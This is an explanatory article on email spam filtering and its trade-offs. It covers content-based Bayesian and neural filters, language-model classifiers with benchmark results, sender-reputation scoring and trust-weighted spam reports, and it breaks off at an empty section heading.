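# Spam filtering as a model for stopping bad actors without restricting whole classes of senders

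## What choice does an open mail system face?

Spam filtering automatically sorts email into messages people want and messages they do not. Spam here means bulk or deceptive messages that the recipient did not ask for and does not want. Filtering matters because email is open, meaning that a person with an account at one provider can write to a stranger at any other without asking permission.

Because of that openness, mail operators have to stop people from abusing their servers, just as operators of online platforms and public AI systems do. They can act against individual misconduct or shut out whole groups in which misconduct is common. Mail operators have tried both for more than 25 years, so email is a good place to compare the two approaches.

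### How a message gets from one server to another

Servers exchange email by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The sending server connects to the recipient's server and gives a name for itself, a return address, the recipient's address and the message, in that order. If the receiving server then answers with the code 250, it accepts responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on. The two servers don't need to have a contract or to have communicated before.

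The receiver can usually learn from this exchange which machine is connecting, but it has only the sender's word for who is behind it. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) ranks the parts of the exchange by how far a receiver can trust them. Spammers "easily and often" forge the server's name and the return address. The recipient's address is correct, since the spammer wants the message to arrive. The IP address, the number that identifies the connecting machine on the internet, is usually correct too.

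Klensin (2008), in the standard *SMTP*, called SMTP mail "inherently insecure" because even a fairly casual user can connect directly to a receiving server and make a message appear to come from somewhere else. Klensin nonetheless opposed attempts to restrict the sender fields, because honest people also fill them with addresses other than their own. For example, an assistant may write on a manager's behalf, or an organisation may want error notices to go to a special address.

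Engineers have since added authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names (the part of an address after the @ sign). They built it around the protocol without changing the open core. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, has been preparing a new edition. *SMTP* (2025), the IETF's July 2025 draft, keeps an old caution that its advice on return addresses "will not prevent mail forgery", and the IETF group revising the standard made "intentionally no breaking changes" to the way existing servers work. In companion guidance, the IETF acknowledged that the need to resist spam had grown since 2008 and advised operators on configuration.

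Klensin wrote in the standard that servers should in principle deliver every message they can, whatever its content. He conceded that this may no longer be practical, since many operators find that unwanted bulk mail "vastly exceeds" the wanted kind. The standard allows a server to refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its owner. But Klensin warned that if owners use that right too freely, email will stop being a way to reach everybody.

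### Why openness invites abuse

Mislove, Post and colleagues, in *Ostra*, traced both the value of open communication and its abuse to the sender's almost negligible cost of reaching one more person. This low cost lets small publishers and swindlers alike reach large audiences. Cormack (2006), in *Email Spam Filtering*, put the response rate a spammer needs at perhaps one in ten thousand, or lower. At that rate, a mailing to a million people pays if a hundred respond, and the spammer has no reason to avoid mailing the other 999,900.

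People other than the spammer bear most of the expense of spam. Lindberg calculated in 1999 that a 10-kilobyte message sent to 10,000 customers of one provider took up 100 megabytes, so forty such mailings would fill a state-of-the-art disk. Storage has become far cheaper since then, but the imbalance persisted. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the full ratio was presumably worse because the harm estimate covers only the United States.

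An obvious remedy is to charge senders or test them. Mislove and colleagues reviewed proposals for a fee on each message, in some versions charged only if the recipient marks the message as unwanted, and for tests that a human sender must pass before delivery. Fees may require a system for tiny payments that critics consider impractical. Tests put off some honest correspondents and block automatic messages that people want, such as those from an online shop. In practice, receivers have mostly had to sort the mail that arrives.

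### The two ways to be wrong

Any sorting system makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a wanted message or lawful user that the system refuses or hides. A miss, also called a false negative, is a spam message or attack that it lets through. Cormack defines the false positive rate as the share of wanted messages that the filter treats as spam, and the miss rate as the share of spam that it treats as wanted.

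The separate totals of wanted mail and spam matter when reading any claim about a filter's accuracy. Suppose a mailbox receives 1,000 wanted messages and 9,000 spam messages in a year. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a miss rate of 1 percent, its owner will see ninety spam messages and lose one wanted message, perhaps without ever learning of the loss.

Most filters score each message for how likely it is to be spam and compare the score with a threshold. A stricter threshold misses less spam but marks more legitimate mail as spam. Cormack treats one filter as better than another if it has lower rates of both errors. If one rate is lower and the other is higher, the choice depends on how much harm each error does to the user. The error counts are also slightly uncertain, because people disagree about whether some messages, perhaps as many as 3 percent, are spam.

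### Where a receiver can draw the line

Suppose a large mail provider has five million customers. One of them opened an account this morning under a false name and is now sending thousands of people a notice that a parcel is waiting, with a link to a page that collects card numbers. The operator of a receiving server elsewhere can stop this at several levels.

At the narrowest level, the receiver blocks the message itself by recognising its wording or link. This stops every copy, even those an accomplice sends from another provider, but it fails when the fraudster rewrites the text and moves the linked page to a new address. It can also block similar-looking mail from honest senders, such as a real courier asking for a customs fee or a worried recipient who forwards the notice to a relative to ask whether it is genuine.

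The receiver can instead block the fraudster's account. Rewording the message then no longer helps, and the provider's other customers are unaffected. If the fraudster had hijacked an existing account, however, its owner would be blocked too. The fraudster can also easily open a new account. Lindberg observed that spammers get round blocks on a return address by changing it "every so often", though such blocks do help during an attack.

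Refusing all mail from the provider's domain blocks any further accounts the fraudster opens there, but it also blocks five million customers. It would do little damage if the fraudster had registered the domain and was its only user. Refusing mail from the IP address of the machine that delivered the fraud is narrower, but at a large provider many customers' mail leaves through the same machines. The harm to innocent senders depends on how many people share the blocked domain or address, and a receiver often cannot tell how many do.

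A mail system can go beyond blocking the domain and block the provider's whole network, meaning all the IP addresses the provider controls. This also stops a fraudster who loses the mail account and rents a server from the same company. But it blocks every other business that rents a server there, including firms with their own domains and clean records whose only link to the fraud is that they use the same provider.

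The widest rules refuse all mail from a country, or from a category such as free mail services. People usually justify these rules by the base rate, the share of a group's mail that is bad. If 98 percent of the mail from a country is spam, refusing all of it looks efficient to a receiver with few correspondents there, but it also blocks the 2 percent that is wanted mail from people who did nothing wrong. A fraudster can avoid the block by sending through a machine abroad, which an honest shopkeeper in that country has no reason to know how to do.

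Early spam blocking could hurt bystanders. Many spammers of the 1990s sent their mail through other people's servers, and Lindberg warned that blocks would fall on those servers "even though they are also victims". Lindberg also described a salesman on a business trip whose own company's server refused to send his mail because his laptop had dialled in from an unfamiliar range of addresses.

### Kinds of rule, and the default

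A content filter classifies a message by its contents. Some use hand-written rules, and others use Bayesian scoring, which estimates the chance that a message is spam from the words in it. A behavioural filter assesses how a sender acts, using signals such as sending volume, history and complaints. Many keep a sender reputation, a running score of past conduct attached to an IP address, domain or account.

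A mail system can also use a blocklist, which names the addresses, domains or networks to refuse and lets everyone else send. An allow-list names the senders or domains to admit, and everyone else faces refusal or extra checks. A class rule admits or refuses senders by a group they belong to, such as a network, country or profession, regardless of their own conduct.

The categories overlap, which causes a good deal of confusion in arguments about blocking. An operator who blocklists one machine because it sent spam last night is judging conduct. If the operator blocks the whole network around that machine, the entry becomes a class rule, although it looks much the same in the blocklist file. An allow-list can also fit both categories. Its keeper may have picked every name on it for good behaviour, but it works as a class rule against everyone who isn't listed.

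Real systems mix all of these. Lindberg recommended that a mail server check an ordered list of rules and apply the first that matches. The operator can then refuse a whole class of senders but still accept a trusted one. One sample list accepts a single named machine before refusing the rest of its domain. It also accepts one IP address before refusing the rest of its range of about 16.8 million addresses.

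Such a list leaves open what happens to a sender who matches none of its entries. One operator may end the list with "accept everyone else" and another with "refuse everyone else". If their other entries are identical, both servers will accept the same known friends and refuse the same known offenders, and will differ only in how they treat strangers. An open mail system must choose which of these two rules to apply by default and which exceptions to make to it.

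A mail system that is open by default can use a content filter or a reputation score to pick out offenders among strangers, while one that is closed by default needs somebody to review requests and let deserving strangers in. Operators can also limit the harm from mistakes. Cormack describes the common practice of moving suspected spam to a quarantine folder, where the recipient can search for a missing message. Lindberg preferred to refuse mail during the connection, usually with a temporary error code, so that the sending server tries again later and the operator has time to notice a badly written rule. Klensin regarded silent deletion as the dangerous option because neither side learns that anything has happened. Lindberg also doubted that any central rule could suit every user, and wanted each person to be able to override the system's settings.

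### Two opposing claims

The case for an open default is that receivers can keep mail usable by targeting bad conduct, without excluding whole groups of senders. Spam is necessarily detectable to some degree. As Cormack points out, a spam message needs a payload, something for the recipient to act on, such as a link, a telephone number or a product name, and a filter can look for it. Spam is also profitable only in bulk, and bulk sending shows up in volumes and complaints. An honest stranger writing to one person produces neither signal and gets through on the first attempt. The argument holds only if the bad conduct becomes visible early and a miss does little enough harm that the receiver can tolerate it and learn from it.

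Current practice gives this side some support. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that the filters of Gmail, the company's mail service, block nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and stop more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malware. These are Google's own figures, and they don't account for legitimate mail blocked by mistake, so a filter that refused every message would score 100 percent. If both figures describe the same stream of mail, as many as 10,000 bad messages a minute could still arrive, and those that steal card numbers are much less tolerable than those that advertise pills.

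The case for a closed default starts from the endless supply of bad senders. A new name costs almost nothing, spammers can take over other people's machines, and each new identity arrives without a record for a reputation score to use. Lindberg pointed out in 1999 that if 99 percent of servers stopped passing on strangers' mail, spammers would find the remaining 1 percent or connect directly to each recipient's server. Listing bad senders is a task that grows with the number of attackers, while the people and organisations a receiver needs to hear from are finite in number and change slowly. On this view, filters only delay spammers, who study them and adapt, and only a list of known good senders can keep working.

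Mislove and colleagues noted that instant messaging services, Skype and LinkedIn used this arrangement, with users having to accept an invitation before the two sides could exchange messages. They also noted that such a list works only if names are hard to forge, because otherwise an attacker can use a name already on the list. Most email in use at the time could not meet that condition. The invitations were a further problem, since an unwanted invitation is itself unwanted communication and the list cannot deal with it.

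## How does a content filter recognise spam?

An open mail system has to judge messages from senders who have no record, and a content filter does this using the message alone. Most content filters learn from examples. People sort old mail into spam and wanted messages, and a program works out what distinguishes the two. Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a method simple enough to work through by hand.

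### Counting words

Graham first spent about six months writing rules himself. One rule, which looked only for the word "click", caught 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his other mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more wanted mail. He then used a program to find the telltale words.

The program splits each sorted message into tokens. Most tokens are words, but prices, server names in the message header and bits of formatting code are tokens too. The program then counts how often each token occurs in the spam and in the wanted mail. The counts revealed signs of spam that Graham had not thought of. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

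Next, the program turns each token's counts into a spam probability. It divides the token's count in spam by the number of spam messages to get a spam rate. It does the same for wanted mail, but doubles the count first, because Graham wanted to reduce false positives. The token's spam probability is its spam rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

Suppose there are 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, and the word "refinance" occurs 380 times in the spam and 10 times in the wanted mail. Its spam rate is 380/4,000, or 0.095. Graham doubled the count for wanted mail, so its rate there is 20/4,000, or 0.005. The spam probability is the spam rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.095/0.100, or 0.95. If "invoice" occurs 50 times in spam and 100 times in wanted mail, the same calculation gives 0.20. A drug name that occurs only in spam would score 1, but Graham limited the values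 to between 0.01 and 0.99. He ignored very rare tokens and gave a word the program had never seen a value of 0.4, which slightly favours wanted mail.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction. It combines them with this formula, in which each *p* is the spam probability of one token:

P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

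A short message might have only three telling tokens, the drug name (0.99), "refinance" (0.95) and "invoice" (0.20). The product of their spam probabilities is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.1881, and the product of the complements is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0004. The message's spam probability is the first product divided by the sum of the two, 0.1881/0.1885, or about 0.998. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the filter catches this message even though "invoice" suggests it is legitimate.

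The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. The drug name makes spam 99 times as likely as wanted mail, "refinance" makes it 19 times as likely, and "invoice" makes it a quarter as likely. Multiplying these gives odds of about 470 to 1 that the message is spam.

Graham's formula assumes that spam and wanted mail are equally common. Garcia, Hoepman and van Nieuwenhuizen (2004), in *Spam Filter Analysis*, gave a fuller version that includes the base rate as another factor. If only one message in ten were spam, the odds in the example would fall from 470 to 1 to about 52 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The evidence in the example is strong enough to outweigh the base rate, but a message with one or two faintly suspicious words could fall on either side of the threshold depending on the base rate.

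### Why the method works although its main assumption is false

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the tokens are independent, meaning that among spam messages and among wanted messages, taken separately, the presence of one word doesn't change the probability that another appears. Words in real messages aren't independent, since a message that mentions refinancing probably also mentions a mortgage.

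Suppose two words always appear together and each has a spam probability of 0.95. Seeing both tells you no more than seeing one, so the probability is still 0.95. The formula counts the evidence twice and gives 0.997. This estimate is poor, but it leads to the same decision, because a filter only has to put the message on the correct side of the threshold. Double counting usually pushes the score further in a direction that was already correct. It also helps explain why Graham found few messages with middling scores, and why the exact threshold hardly mattered to him.

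A filter can misclassify a message when several related words all count as evidence for the wrong answer. One advertisement got past Graham's filter because it contained "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", all common in a programmer's ordinary mail. The formula treated each word as separate evidence, at 99 to 1, that the message was legitimate, although together the words showed little more than that it was about programming.

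### The message as the spammer's weak point

Graham wrote that "the Achilles heel of the spammers is their message", because spam has to carry a payload, a point Cormack later made too. To get past a Bayesian filter, the sales pitch would have to look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which differs for each recipient. Graham received a lot of mail containing the word "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so for him the word worked almost like a password. He proposed giving each user a personal filter, which the user would train by deleting ordinary mail with one button and spam with another.

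He also expected filters to damage the spam business. If only bland messages with a link could get through, fewer people would respond, and he estimated that no more than 15 in a million were responding already. Spammers could try other tactics, such as disguising their wording, but the economic argument doesn't require a perfect filter.

In Graham's test, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives. He had about 4,000 messages of each kind. Even if the filter had never seen the wanted messages before, no errors in 4,000 would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.075 percent. However, the essay describes no separate test set, and a filter tends to do better on mail it has already learned from. All the mail was also Graham's, and his vocabulary was unusually easy to distinguish from a spammer's.

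A provider that runs one filter for all its customers can't rely on any one person's vocabulary. Garcia and colleagues simulated mail traffic and found that Bayesian filters worked best for individual users, while the SpamAssassin program's scoring method worked best on a shared server. The legitimate mail in their simulation consisted of posts from public newsgroups, so the result is suggestive at most.

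### Adding up weak signals

SpamAssassin, a free filter that Justin Mason first released in 2001, runs many tests on each message. Every test that matches adds or subtracts points. Suppose an operator sets the spam threshold at 5 points. A subject line in capitals might add 1.5 points, a link to a known spam site 2.5, and suspicious wording 2. A message that matches all three tests would total 6 points and count as spam. A relative's note that matches only the test for capitals would score 1.5 and get through.

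SpamAssassin takes some of its points from a built-in Bayesian filter and others from blocklists and authentication checks, so it is not purely a content filter. Its point system lets an operator use evidence that would be too weak or too unfair to justify blocking a message by itself.

Graham complained that nobody knows what such a score means, whereas a probability has a clear meaning, but the two are more alike than he suggested. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying odds if the points are logarithms of the odds. In the earlier example, the natural logarithms of 99, 19 and 1/4 are 4.60, 2.94 and −1.39, which add up to 6.15, or odds of about 470 to 1. Graham's own output was not a true probability either, since he doubled some counts, capped others and assumed independence.

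The more important difference is how the two methods set their weights. Graham calculated each token's weight separately. Early versions of SpamAssassin used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of weights and keeps the versions that sort mail best. The algorithm adjusts the weights together, so it can reduce the points for tests that tend to match the same messages.

### The TREC tests

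Developers tested early filters on different mailboxes, which made their claims hard to compare. From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public software trials, ran filters on the same mail. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reported on the first round, which covered 53 filters and 318,482 messages.

The organisers of the TREC 2005 spam track fed each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter had to return a verdict and a score, and then the organisers gave it the right answer, as an ideally diligent user would. Three of the mail collections were private. The organisers built a public one from the emails of Enron, a failed energy company, after American regulators published them. They added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and altered the names, dates and headers so that the spam seemed to have reached Enron's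 staff in 2001 and 2002 (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*). The finished collection held 39,399 wanted messages and 52,790 spam messages.

The table gives results for five of the filters on that collection. The last column gives results with each filter's threshold set to block 0.1 percent of wanted mail.

| Filter | Wanted mail blocked | Spam missed | Spam missed at 0.1% of wanted mail blocked |
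|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| SpamAssassin (Bayesian part only) | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| DSPAM | 1.04% | 0.99% | 88.8% |

At their original settings, Bogofilter blocked about 4 wanted messages and missed some 5,500 spam messages, while CRM114 blocked about 1,000 wanted messages and missed only 79. Most of this difference comes from the thresholds their makers chose, and at the same false positive rate the two filters perform almost alike. DSPAM's two error rates were both about 1 percent, but it would have missed most spam if its threshold had been set to block no more than one wanted message in a thousand.

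The best filter at that stricter setting, from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, used a data compression program instead of counting words. The program saves space by predicting the next character from those before it. A filter of this kind builds one set of predictions from spam and another from wanted mail, then classifies a new message by which set predicts it better. Cormack called the success of these filters the most startling result of the trial.

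The organisers' perfect feedback made the task easier than real filtering, because people report mistakes late or not at all. In one private collection, a user known as Mr. X had corrected his filter's errors as he noticed them. When Cormack and Lynam checked his mail, they found 421 spam messages still labelled as wanted. Measured against his labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to have a false positive rate of more than 4 percent.

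*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes a later round of tests in which filters received feedback late or from only some users. In another test, a filter could select a limited number of messages to have correctly labelled as spam or legitimate. David Sculley and Gabriel Wachman of Tufts University found that a filter that selected these messages well performed nearly as well as one given the correct label for every message. A provider can therefore learn a good deal by checking a small share of its mail, if it checks the messages that are hardest for its filter to classify.

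### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Graham's filter ignored word order, and he saw that this discarded information. The word "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96 in his mail, but he expected "special offers" to score 0.99 and "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers") to score 0.1 or less.

Neural text models take this idea further by representing each token as a list of numbers and adjusting the list according to the other tokens in the message. The word "offers" therefore gets different numbers in a sales pitch than in a sentence about engineering. A final step converts the numbers into a spam score. During training, a program compares that score with the correct label for thousands of messages already sorted, and adjusts the model slightly each time to reduce the error. Developers often start from BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that had already learned general patterns of language.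 An operator can also use a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, without special training by asking it whether a message is a scam.

Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, announced that Google had trained a language model for Gmail on phishing, malware and spam. The model blocked 20 percent more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, according to Wen, who also repeated the company's claim that Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam. If the older filters already came close to that figure, a new model could not block 20 percent more of the same mail, so the 20 percent must refer to something narrower that Google doesn't specify.

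Google says Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam but doesn't give a false positive rate with that figure. In the 2005 TREC tests, CRM114 blocked 99.85 percent of the spam in the public collection, but it also blocked one in every 39 wanted messages. Gmail may block far fewer wanted messages, but its catch rate can't show that. Google also doesn't explain how it counts spam that got through and that nobody reported.

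Independent tests report both missed spam and wrongly flagged mail. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared three models on public collections of email, aiming to set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 1 percent of wanted mail. A BERT model they trained on about 26,000 messages caught 99.6 percent of the spam and phishing and flagged 0.8 percent of the wanted mail. Without special training, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 93.8 percent and flagged 4.0 percent, while GPT-4o caught 88.7 percent and flagged 1.5 percent.

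The chatbot models did worse partly because their scores were coarse. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so many messages tied and the threshold could not be finely adjusted. When Bista and colleagues reset the thresholds using 2,000 messages known to be wanted, Claude's false positive rate fell to 0.8 percent, but it caught only 87.5 percent of the bad mail, and GPT-4o caught only 56.4 percent.

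When bad mail is rare, even BERT's low error rate can mean that many flagged messages are wanted ones. Bista and colleagues calculated that if 2 percent of messages were bad, the original threshold would flag 83 wanted messages in every 10,000. About three in ten flagged messages would be wanted.

BERT also had an advantage it might lose in a real mailbox, because its training and test messages came from the same collections. A simple program could identify a message's collection 97.7 percent of the time, so BERT may have learned some quirks of the collections as well as the signs of spam. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) found that a trained BERT model performed poorly on unfamiliar scams, while large language models performed better.

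The best of the nine language models tested gave the right answer only about 65 percent of the time, but the task was harder than ordinary filtering. The models had to label 2,742 pieces of text, many of them from screenshots that worried people had posted online, as "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". A score of 65 percent therefore doesn't mean that 35 percent of scams got through. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in all these tests.

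Content filters can make more errors with some groups of senders than with others. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, measured accuracy of 88 to 95 percent for three models on an even mix of safe and phishing emails. They then translated a smaller set into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the safe emails in English but an average of 24.1 percent in the other languages. The rate rose from 10.0 to 13.7 percent for GPT-4o and from 24.1 to 43.3 percent for Grok-3. These figures are rough because each language had only 170 safe emails and the translations were done by machine. But they suggest that a content filter can work partly like a rule against a whole class of senders, even when nobody has instructed it to treat speakers of a language differently.

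### When the text is not enough

Language models are much better at recognising fraud than unwanted advertising. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had two models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Most of the emails were AI-written variations on 3,300 real ones. Given only the subject and text, Gemini-3.1-Pro, the better of the two, mistook just 33 phishing emails for valid mail, but it recognised only 29 percent of the spam and labelled most of the rest as valid. Adding the sender's address, links and attachment names reduced its errors on phishing but lowered the share of spam it recognised to 25 percent.

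A fraudulent message usually contains evidence of the fraud, such as a false claim to be from a bank, but an unwanted advertisement may read exactly like one the recipient signed up for. The labels in this test are also debatable, since many people would count some of the messages labelled spam as ordinary marketing. For 802 of the 2,742 texts that Topcuoglu and colleagues collected, even expert labellers needed further information, such as the sender's address, to choose a label.

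Error notices raise the same problem. When a spammer forges someone's return address, legitimate mail servers send that person notices about messages they never wrote. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes a test in which six filters caught 98 percent of spam overall but misjudged nearly all of these notices. The notices have the same wording as genuine ones, which people want to receive.

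Cormack and Lynam ran into this difficulty when they labelled the Enron mail by hand. They first marked many sports betting announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, and later changed their minds. To judge such mail consistently, they had to build a tool to search the collection and see everything a sender had sent, and to whom.

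## How does a filter judge a sender by its conduct?

Cormack and Lynam could label some of the Enron mail only after looking up what else each sender had sent. A behavioural filter keeps this kind of record for every sender and checks it whenever new mail arrives. It can refuse a connection from a known spammer's machine before receiving any message.

### What goes into the record

Volume is the simplest signal, but high volume alone proves little because banks and newspapers also send in bulk. A filter therefore compares each sender's volume with its past volume. A bookshop that has emailed 2,000 customers every Friday for years raises no suspicion. If its server sends 200,000 messages one Tuesday night, somebody has probably broken into it.

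Mail to dead addresses is another clue. A sender who has bought an old list, or who guesses at addresses, will write to many accounts that have closed or never existed. The receiving server can check each address against its list of accounts and count the failures.

Some operators also keep spam traps, which are addresses that no person uses. If an operator has never given such an address to anyone, nobody can have asked for mail there, so even one message counts against its sender. The evidence is weaker if the trap once belonged to a real person. It is also weaker if the trap resembles a real address, because an honest shop may write to it after a customer mistypes their own.

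The complaint rate, the share of a sender's delivered messages that recipients mark as spam, reflects recipients' wishes most directly, but it can be misleading. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a guide to the service that shows senders how Gmail rates them, says the rate covers only mail that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients. Suppose 10,000 messages reach inboxes and 40 people complain, a rate of 0.4 percent. If Gmail then sends most of the sender's next mailing to spam folders, where few people see it, the rate may fall to zero even though the sender has changed nothing. Google therefore warns senders that a very low rate may be a bad sign.

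When Gmail rates a sender, it also counts messages that its own filters have flagged. A content filter's mistakes can therefore damage a sender's reputation, which puts more of the sender's mail in the spam folder, where recipients are less likely to notice and correct the mistakes. If a content filter wrongly flags more mail in Bangla than in English, as the language models did in the tests by Hasan and colleagues, people who write in Bangla may get worse reputations.

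### A score that fades

A filter combines these signals into a sender reputation. Google rates the domains and IP addresses that send mail to Gmail as high, medium, low or bad. Gmail rarely marks mail from a sender rated high as spam, and it rejects or marks as spam almost everything from a sender rated bad.

A filter has to give recent conduct more weight than old conduct, because an address can pass into other hands. Menahem and Puzis (2012), in *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set*, gave the example of a bankrupt firm whose address attracts spammers because it still has a good reputation. They also described a small business whose infected computer sends spam until somebody cleans it, after which the business should be able to recover its good reputation.

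A simple way to make a score fade is to add 90 percent of yesterday's score to 10 percent of the share of today's mail that was spam. Suppose the small business starts at 0 and its infected computer sends nothing but spam for five days. The score rises to 0.10 on the first day and 0.41 by the fifth. After the owner cleans the computer, the score takes two weeks to fall below 0.10 again.

If the filter kept only half of yesterday's score, it would react much faster. The score would reach 0.97 in five days and fall below 0.10 after four clean days. This would help the small business, but also any spammer who could pause for four days.

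### Senders with almost no history

A reputation score works only if a receiver gets enough mail from each sender. Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006) showed how often this condition fails. They registered a domain with no real users, which acted as a large spam trap, and collected everything it received over 17 months. About 10 million spam messages arrived from 1.2 million IP addresses.

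About 85 percent of those addresses sent the domain fewer than ten messages. Many probably belonged to ordinary people whose computers spammers had infected and controlled remotely. The researchers had a list of machines infected with Bobax, one program that gave spammers this control. About three-quarters of those machines that sent spam to the domain did so only during a single period of less than two minutes.

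In Ramachandran and Feamster's study, the busiest 11.6 percent of the addresses sent 65 percent of the spam, so a record of individual addresses could have helped against much of it. They concluded that blocking individual addresses might not help much unless receivers shared information, but their study covered only one domain, and a large provider would have seen more mail from each address.

The networks behind the addresses were more stable. Twenty networks sent 36 percent of the spam. Most of them were not among the ten largest sources in a sample of 700,000 legitimate messages from a large provider. Ramachandran and Feamster suggested treating mail from spam-heavy networks with more suspicion.

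That suspicion would also fall on honest senders who use the same networks. Microsoft's network, for example, was a leading source of both spam and wanted mail. If a network's record is only one signal among several, a sender's own good conduct can outweigh it.

### What a week of history can predict

Menahem and Puzis studied a much fuller record, covering a week of mail at T-Online, a large German internet provider. It included 9.5 million messages from 678,509 IP addresses. T-Online had already used a blocklist to refuse the worst senders, and 12 percent of the remaining mail was spam.

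For each address, the researchers calculated statistics over the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. These included the number of messages, the number of recipients and the share of messages that were spam. The short periods can reveal a sudden change, while the long ones show a sender's usual behaviour. The researchers then trained a machine learning program to predict from these statistics what the sender would do in the next hour.

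About a quarter of senders switched between spam and wanted mail within a day, so the program had to allow for this. The version with the fewest false positives predicted whether a sender was about to switch. If it predicted no switch, it blocked the sender when more than half of the sender's mail over the past 16 hours had been spam.

In a test on 50,000 addresses, this version caught 94.0 percent of the spam that had got past the blocklist and blocked 0.5 percent of the wanted mail. A simpler rule, similar to the one T-Online was already using, looked only at the sender's past share of spam. It caught 76.1 percent of the spam and blocked 0.2 percent of the wanted mail. In 10,000 messages with T-Online's mix of mail, this version would stop about 220 more spam messages than the simpler rule but would also block about 26 more wanted ones.

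A commercial content filter labelled the 9.5 million messages, since there were too many to check by hand. The study therefore measured how well a sender's history predicts a content filter's labels, including the wrong ones. That history also consisted partly of the same filter's earlier labels, so this behavioural filter needed a content filter to learn from.

Menahem and Puzis also reported that their method let more than four in five messages skip the content filter, which saves a provider a lot of computing. That figure is an average over 14 runs with different settings, in which the method blocked between 4 and 33 percent of wanted mail, so it shouldn't be paired with the 0.5 percent false positive rate.

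Failed deliveries were almost useless for telling spam from wanted mail in this log, perhaps because the blocklist had already removed the senders who guess at addresses. The number of recipients per message was much more useful. The method caught less spam when it updated its lists less often, and the researchers attributed this to infected machines that send a short burst and then stop.

### Whose complaints should count?

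Recipients' reports can show that a message is unwanted even when its text and sender look normal. But some people press the spam button to leave a mailing list they once joined, and a spammer can open accounts and mark his own messages as "not spam". *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) proposed giving each user a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the accuracy of their past reports.

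Their system groups nearly identical messages into a campaign and adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who reported it as spam. If the total passes a threshold, the system treats the whole campaign as spam. It then rewards some of the first people to report the campaign and penalises anyone who marks the same message as "not spam":

After a correct spam report: new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

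After a wrong "not spam" report: new trust = old trust − β × old trust

In the main experiment α was 0.3 and β was 0.5, so a new user's trust rises from 0 to 0.30 after one rewarded report, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. One wrong "not spam" report then halves it to 0.33. Users can earn only one reward a day, but every mistake lowers their trust. If α were 0.1 and the system counted reports only from users with a trust of at least 0.9, a spammer would need at least 22 days of rewarded reports before an account had any influence.

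Zheleva and colleagues simulated the system using 30 days of real reports from a large mail provider. A group of 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1 percent of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8 percent of the known spam campaigns that its filter had missed. That figure applies when one trusted report is enough to mark a campaign as spam. Coverage dropped sharply when the system required several.

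Trusted users also reported faster. Their reports came on average at least a day before everyone else's for 36 percent of the campaigns, and later for only 6 percent. The researchers could not measure how much wanted mail these users would have blocked, because the data did not identify which reported messages were legitimate.

They then tested the system against dishonest reporters in an artificial population of 1,000 users, 15 percent of whom were malicious. The table shows how three settings changed the group of trusted users.

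| Setting | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users in the trusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Trust hard to gain, easy to lose (α = 0.1, β = 0.9) | 0% | 78% |
| Middle setting (α = 0.3, β = 0.5) | 5% | 95% |
| Trust easy to gain, hard to lose (α = 0.5, β = 0.1) | 14% | 100% |

The strictest setting kept the malicious users out but also excluded 22 percent of the honest ones. It worked less well when malicious users built trust by making mostly correct reports.

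The design protects recipients better than honest bulk senders. A user loses trust by vouching for spam, but not by reporting wanted mail as spam. People who dislike a newsletter could earn trust by reporting real spam, then subscribe to the newsletter and report every issue. Zheleva and colleagues thought personal mail was safe from this attack because other people would not receive the same message, but they accepted that mailing lists were at risk.

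### Checking the sender's name

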